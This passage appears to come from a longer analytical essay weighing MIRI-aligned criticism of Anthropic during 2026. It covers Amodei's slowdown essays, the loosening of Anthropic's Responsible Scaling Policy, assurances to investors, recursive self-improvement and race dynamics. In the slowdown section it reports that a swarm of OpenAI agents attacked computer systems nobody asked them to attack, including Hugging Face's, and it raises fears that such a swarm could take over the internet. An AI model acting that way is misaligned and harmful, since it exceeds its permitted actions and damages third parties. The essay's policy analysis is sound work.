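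Mowshowitz agreed with much of this in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, an otherwise fairly favourable review of Amodei's essay. He noted that Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AI might take over or that everyone might die, which makes the warning easier to ignore for readers who would rather not hear it. He also linked to a summary of the essay on X, with three million views, that presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. That single summary is some evidence, though limited, of what casual readers took away.

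In April, Alexander suggested that Amodei's tone was an attempt to convey the danger while signalling that he was not one of "those MIRI people", to reach readers whom MIRI had put off. Shlegeris replied that Amodei's core audience has never heard of MIRI and finds talk of catastrophe implausible on its face. If Shlegeris is right, attacking doomers does little to win that audience over and gives people who know nothing about the subject a reason to ignore the most worried researchers.

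### The calls for a slowdown

In the January essay Amodei also wrote that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". But in a June report, covered in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), Anthropic said a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing". In late July, as Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei and several of his co-founders joined more than 1,200 employees of leading labs in asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary.

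On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). This is about as plain as anything Bensinger had asked for, though it came from Hubinger's own X account and not from a company announcement.

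Amodei (2026) followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote in bold, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier lab, that companies in democracies agree to limit the speed of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

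*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct. A few days later, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) described Amodei's plan as the most detailed of the executives' proposals and reported that OpenAI had also promised to admit outside evaluators.

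After this, nobody could fairly accuse Amodei of trying to keep worried people quiet. Whether he had done so earlier depends on whether his beliefs changed or only his willingness to state them. He says his beliefs changed because events had convinced him over the preceding few months, which fits Shlegeris's view that he had been sincere all along.

It also fits Bensinger's other complaint, that Anthropic's leaders don't act on a danger until they have seen it. Amodei defends having waited, arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But his warning about the internet concerns a system that did not yet exist, so he does not refuse on principle to speculate. He extrapolates a few months ahead from an incident,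 whereas MIRI reasons about superintelligence from general arguments.

In April Bensinger had told people in EA that their sense of what the public would listen to had "failed you a thousand times over in recent years". Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him, which counts in Bensinger's favour, though much had changed since April. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed people, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, warned that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's resistance to mandatory audits as an example.

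In his November follow-up, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei still feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Greenblatt had found much the same fault in January. Amodei now tells readers both that AI is dangerous enough to slow down and that good choices can make the danger very small. Hubinger, rather than Amodei, admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence.

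## Anthropic's commitments, and whether a careful company should be in the race

In his long reply to Alexander in April 2026, Bensinger also accused Anthropic of lying to the public about its RSP being a binding commitment, lying to its investors about not accelerating AI capabilities, and deliberately pursuing recursive self-improvement, which he thinks may leave the world with years less time to prepare. Lying means saying something you believe to be false. Anthropic's leaders did not lie if they meant a promise when they made it and broke it later, or if an investor misunderstood them and heard a promise that nobody made.

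### The scaling policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In bold type on the second page, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It also wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such risk from its own acceptable, but it made an exception for an emergency in which a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe.

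Evan Hubinger defended the idea in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). He had spent three years at MIRI before joining Anthropic and had helped draft the policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into RSPs. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities, stop scaling when a model reached a set level, and resume only after meeting safety and security targets. Hubinger argued that companies would accept this more readily than an immediate pause, because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models. Governments would then turn the voluntary commitments into law. He acknowledged that researchers could test whether a model was able to do something dangerous but could not reliably test whether it would try. If they still couldn't tell by the time models might be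 able to take over, labs would have to stop until they could.

Some commenters feared that policymakers would view these policies too favourably. One warned that safety advocates might secure something they thought implied a later pause, but that the labs might interpret it differently at the crucial moment and continue with government backing.

Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It dropped the promise to plan for a pause and did not announce the change. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, and acknowledged this only in March 2025. That May, a week before it released the first model to need its third level of protection, it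 changed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The company hopes to promote the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

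Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards. It doesn't promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation people worried about a race fear most. Anthropic (2026) added a clarification in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

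### Did Anthropic lie about the policy?

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He and the evaluation nonprofit METR, which developed the idea with him, had wanted to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He thought the policy had achieved some of this, for example that Anthropic had made its models harder to trick into helping with biological weapons because the RSP gave many teams a shared target.

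Karnofsky thought the later targets were out of reach. People generally understood the old policy to require that Anthropic protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from government-backed hackers once its models became capable enough, which the company's leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except by pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business to a similar degree, and he thought this would be a bad idea for Anthropic. A company in that position also has a reason to avoid concluding that its model has crossed the threshold, a problem that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists among the justifications for the change.

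Aysja Johnson replied that dropping the pause was "the breaking of a meaningful promise". She wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that it would stop if danger passed a certain point. Some had made career decisions because of that rule. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

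Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He also cited a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". In 2026 Hubinger explained that he had been describing what the text required, not predicting that the text would stay the same. He was right about the text, but the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would really pause. Habryka pointed out that this depended on whether its leaders still wanted the rule when it became burdensome.

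Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In version 3, the company describes the old policy as a commitment to keep its models' risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which makes it hard to argue that outsiders had simply misread a flexible document.

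Bensinger is right that Anthropic presented the RSP as a commitment and then abandoned it, but he has not shown that anyone lied. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Hubinger seems to have believed what he wrote in 2023. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who argued for dropping the commitments, was not at Anthropic when it made them. The best evidence for a lie comes from another critic, who reported being told by people familiar with the leaders' thinking that the policy's wording was irrelevant to the leaders' decisions. If that was already true in 2023, the public assurances were dishonest. But the sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't establish what the leaders thought when they wrote the first version.

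### What Anthropic told its investors

The accusation about investors relies mainly on Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic who co-founded Facebook and is the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. He came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, had the similar impression that Anthropic would build models at or even beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. A critic of the company later reported that another early investor, Nishad Singh of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression.

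For a while Anthropic acted accordingly. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release Claude to the public until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as pushing the frontier. When someone raised Moskovitz's account with Anthropic employees, some answered that there had never been an explicit commitment, and that holding back might have been the company's working priority a couple of years earlier. By 2026 the company's attitude had almost reversed. Mowshowitz reports that it said "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that Amodei later agreed could have been handled better.

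A misunderstanding is unlikely if several people separately came away with the same idea. Amodei may have changed his mind without telling them, or he may have spoken loosely enough to reassure them without promising anything. Either would be a serious failing in someone raising money to build dangerous technology. But to call it a lie, Bensinger would need evidence that Amodei already intended to compete at the frontier when he gave these assurances, and none of the accounts includes a written promise. In Gwern's account, Anthropic could also do a great deal of capabilities work as long as it did not release the results first. That is narrower than the assurance Bensinger describes, that Anthropic would not accelerate capabilities at all.

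### Recursive self-improvement

The charge about recursive self-improvement is the best supported, because Anthropic hardly disputes the facts. In September 2026 Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that the frontier companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated concerns. According to Mowshowitz, the list included using massive computing power to accelerate AI research and having Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and pointed out that they predated his call to slow down.

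In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By the time AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic intends to have security projects of unprecedented ambition under way and to keep logs of all critical development work, with AI checking them for signs of trouble. But it wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

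Bensinger's estimate that this could take years off the time remaining is harder to check. OpenAI is pursuing the same goal, so Anthropic shortens that time only to the extent that the race would be slower without Anthropic.

### Who has to prove what

Bensinger thinks the labs have the burden of proof backwards. In ordinary engineering, the people who build something must show that it is safe, and "you can't prove this will kill people" would not get a bridge approved. He accuses Anthropic's leaders of asking sceptics to prove that alignment is impossible, while asking anyone who wants an international agreement to prove that governments can make one. He says they then assume that governments can't, and feel free to do things that make an agreement harder. Shlegeris, who rejected most of Bensinger's April post, found this criticism of Anthropic somewhat reasonable.

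Bensinger can point to Amodei's statement in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that people would have no way to control the technology. But Anthropic accepts the engineer's standard in version 3 of its RSP, which recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not cause a catastrophe. The company won't promise to meet that standard while a close rival ignores it. Its defence therefore depends on competition, and works only if an agreement to bind everyone is unattainable.

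The two burdens aren't quite parallel, though. An engineer can avoid the danger of an unsafe bridge by not building it, but if a careful lab doesn't build superintelligence, a careless one might. Someone choosing between bad options should compare how likely each is to work, without treating either as the default. Bensinger made this comparison in 2024, in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had urged the United States to stay ahead of China and align superintelligence along the way. Bensinger said that banning superintelligence would be easier than aligning it in a hurry.

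Alexander objected in 2026 that governments had never banned anything as economically valuable and as far along as AI, at least not well enough to serve as a model. Bensinger conceded that his remarks about how readily governments ban things would be too glib if he had meant a ban was simple. "It isn't easy", he wrote. This doesn't contradict what he told Aschenbrenner, since a ban can be very hard and still be easier than solving alignment in a few years. Whether it is easier depends on how hard alignment is, which the two sides have never agreed on.

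Amodei's doubts about a ban are mainly about China. In remarks that Alexander quoted, he said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both countries slow down. He preferred to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would give the leading Western labs spare time, and he was confident that he and Demis Hassabis could work out together how to use it. Bensinger complains that Amodei called for a race against China earlier and more loudly than any other AI chief executive, and that this undermined the agreement whose absence Amodei then gives as his reason for racing. Amodei's September call for talks with authoritarian governments partly answers this complaint.

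The plan to gain time by staying ahead also has a weakness that the RSP helped to hide. If a rival government can copy the leader's best model, a lead of a year or two may leave very little time for caution. Habryka recalled telling people that China could simply steal the weights of any really powerful model. They answered that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. In 2026 Karnofsky cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

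### Would the race be worse without Anthropic?

Alexander defended Anthropic mainly by imagining the world without it. If MIRI had had its way, he argued, no safety-minded people would have joined the labs, and the race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, none of which would have an alignment team that did much beyond stopping models from saying bad words. The world would have gained a couple of years, but he thought they would have been worthless. In his view, it matters how alert people are by the time AI becomes dangerous, and without Anthropic's warnings they would have become alert correspondingly later.

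He also thought that people who fear AI should try many desperate strategies at once, including a pause and building AI carefully, since any of them might fail. He accused MIRI and a few activists of sabotaging everyone else's strategies to force people into their own, and worried that they would use any support they got for "knifing other safety advocates" while Sam Altman built AGI anyway. He later narrowed this complaint to Bensinger, the campaign group PauseAI and, to some extent, Yudkowsky.

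Bensinger asked how his posts were supposed to sabotage anything. He asked whether an Anthropic researcher would become too depressed to study the insides of models unless Bensinger called the company the good guys, or whether Anthropic would lose its lead because MIRI's staff said that all the labs were behaving atrociously. He said that Alexander should point out any false claims, but that falsehood would be an equally good objection to praise. He had also heard OpenAI's early supporters argue for backing the better lab.

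Bensinger is right that criticism alone doesn't stop Anthropic from doing safety research. But it could discourage good researchers from joining, which is presumably part of his aim, since he objects to EA supplying the company with staff. That would be a loss only if Anthropic makes things better.

An example shows what the answer turns on. The numbers are invented for illustration and are neither side's estimate. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 30% if another company does. Without Anthropic in the race, the risk is 30%. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning, the total becomes

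(1/3 × 15%) + (2/3 × 30%) = 25%.

Suppose Anthropic's presence lowers the risk from 30% to 25%, but also makes everyone race faster, which raises the risk by a fifth whoever wins. The risk is then back to 30%.

The result depends heavily on Anthropic's chance of winning. If that chance is one in ten, the total risk before any effect of racing is 28.5%, and racing cancels the benefit if it raises that total by little more than 5%. Amodei would add that Anthropic also makes its rivals safer. In his October reply to Calvin, as quoted by Mowshowitz, he called this a "race to the top" and said it works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. If Anthropic's example cut the rivals' risk from 30% to 27%, the total in the original case would fall to 23%, and faster racing would have to raise it by about 30% to cancel the gain. The calculation also assumes that the danger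 ends once somebody wins. If other companies go on to build superintelligence anyway, Anthropic's care protects people less than these figures suggest.

Bensinger also contrasts the labs' cost-benefit reasoning with an engineer's "sacred responsibility and duty" not to build things that will harm others. On that view, a company may not impose a 15% risk of death on everyone just because somebody else would impose 30%. In an earlier LessWrong argument, one critic of Anthropic compared this restraint to refusing to kill one person even when an assassin threatens to kill two if you refuse. His opponent answered that the rule against murder works because almost everybody keeps it, whereas the other labs would carry on if Anthropic stopped. The critic doubted that they would, because a company that gave up billions of dollars for fear of causing extinction would frighten people everywhere, including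 its rivals' staff. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks a lone pause today would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw.

### Evidence from late 2026

Benton's departure supports part of each side's case. He wrote that many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they stay, but less conscientious people will replace them if they leave. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. But he did not ask for an immediate halt, and he thought even holding progress at its current pace could be a win. He also thought companies needed legal protection from antitrust law to agree on restraint. He left to join METR because he doubted the public would demand restraint while nobody outside the companies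 could see what was happening.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. This partly addresses the worry about trusting a company that can rewrite its own policy, and it is the kind of example Amodei hopes rivals will follow. But METR can only report what it finds, and cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

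Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is some evidence against Alexander's picture of what OpenAI would be like without Anthropic, unless Anthropic's example made OpenAI more careful. That is possible, but the episode can't establish it. The episode also shows that a frontier lab can hold back a model on its own without dropping out of the race. The delay was short, however. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.
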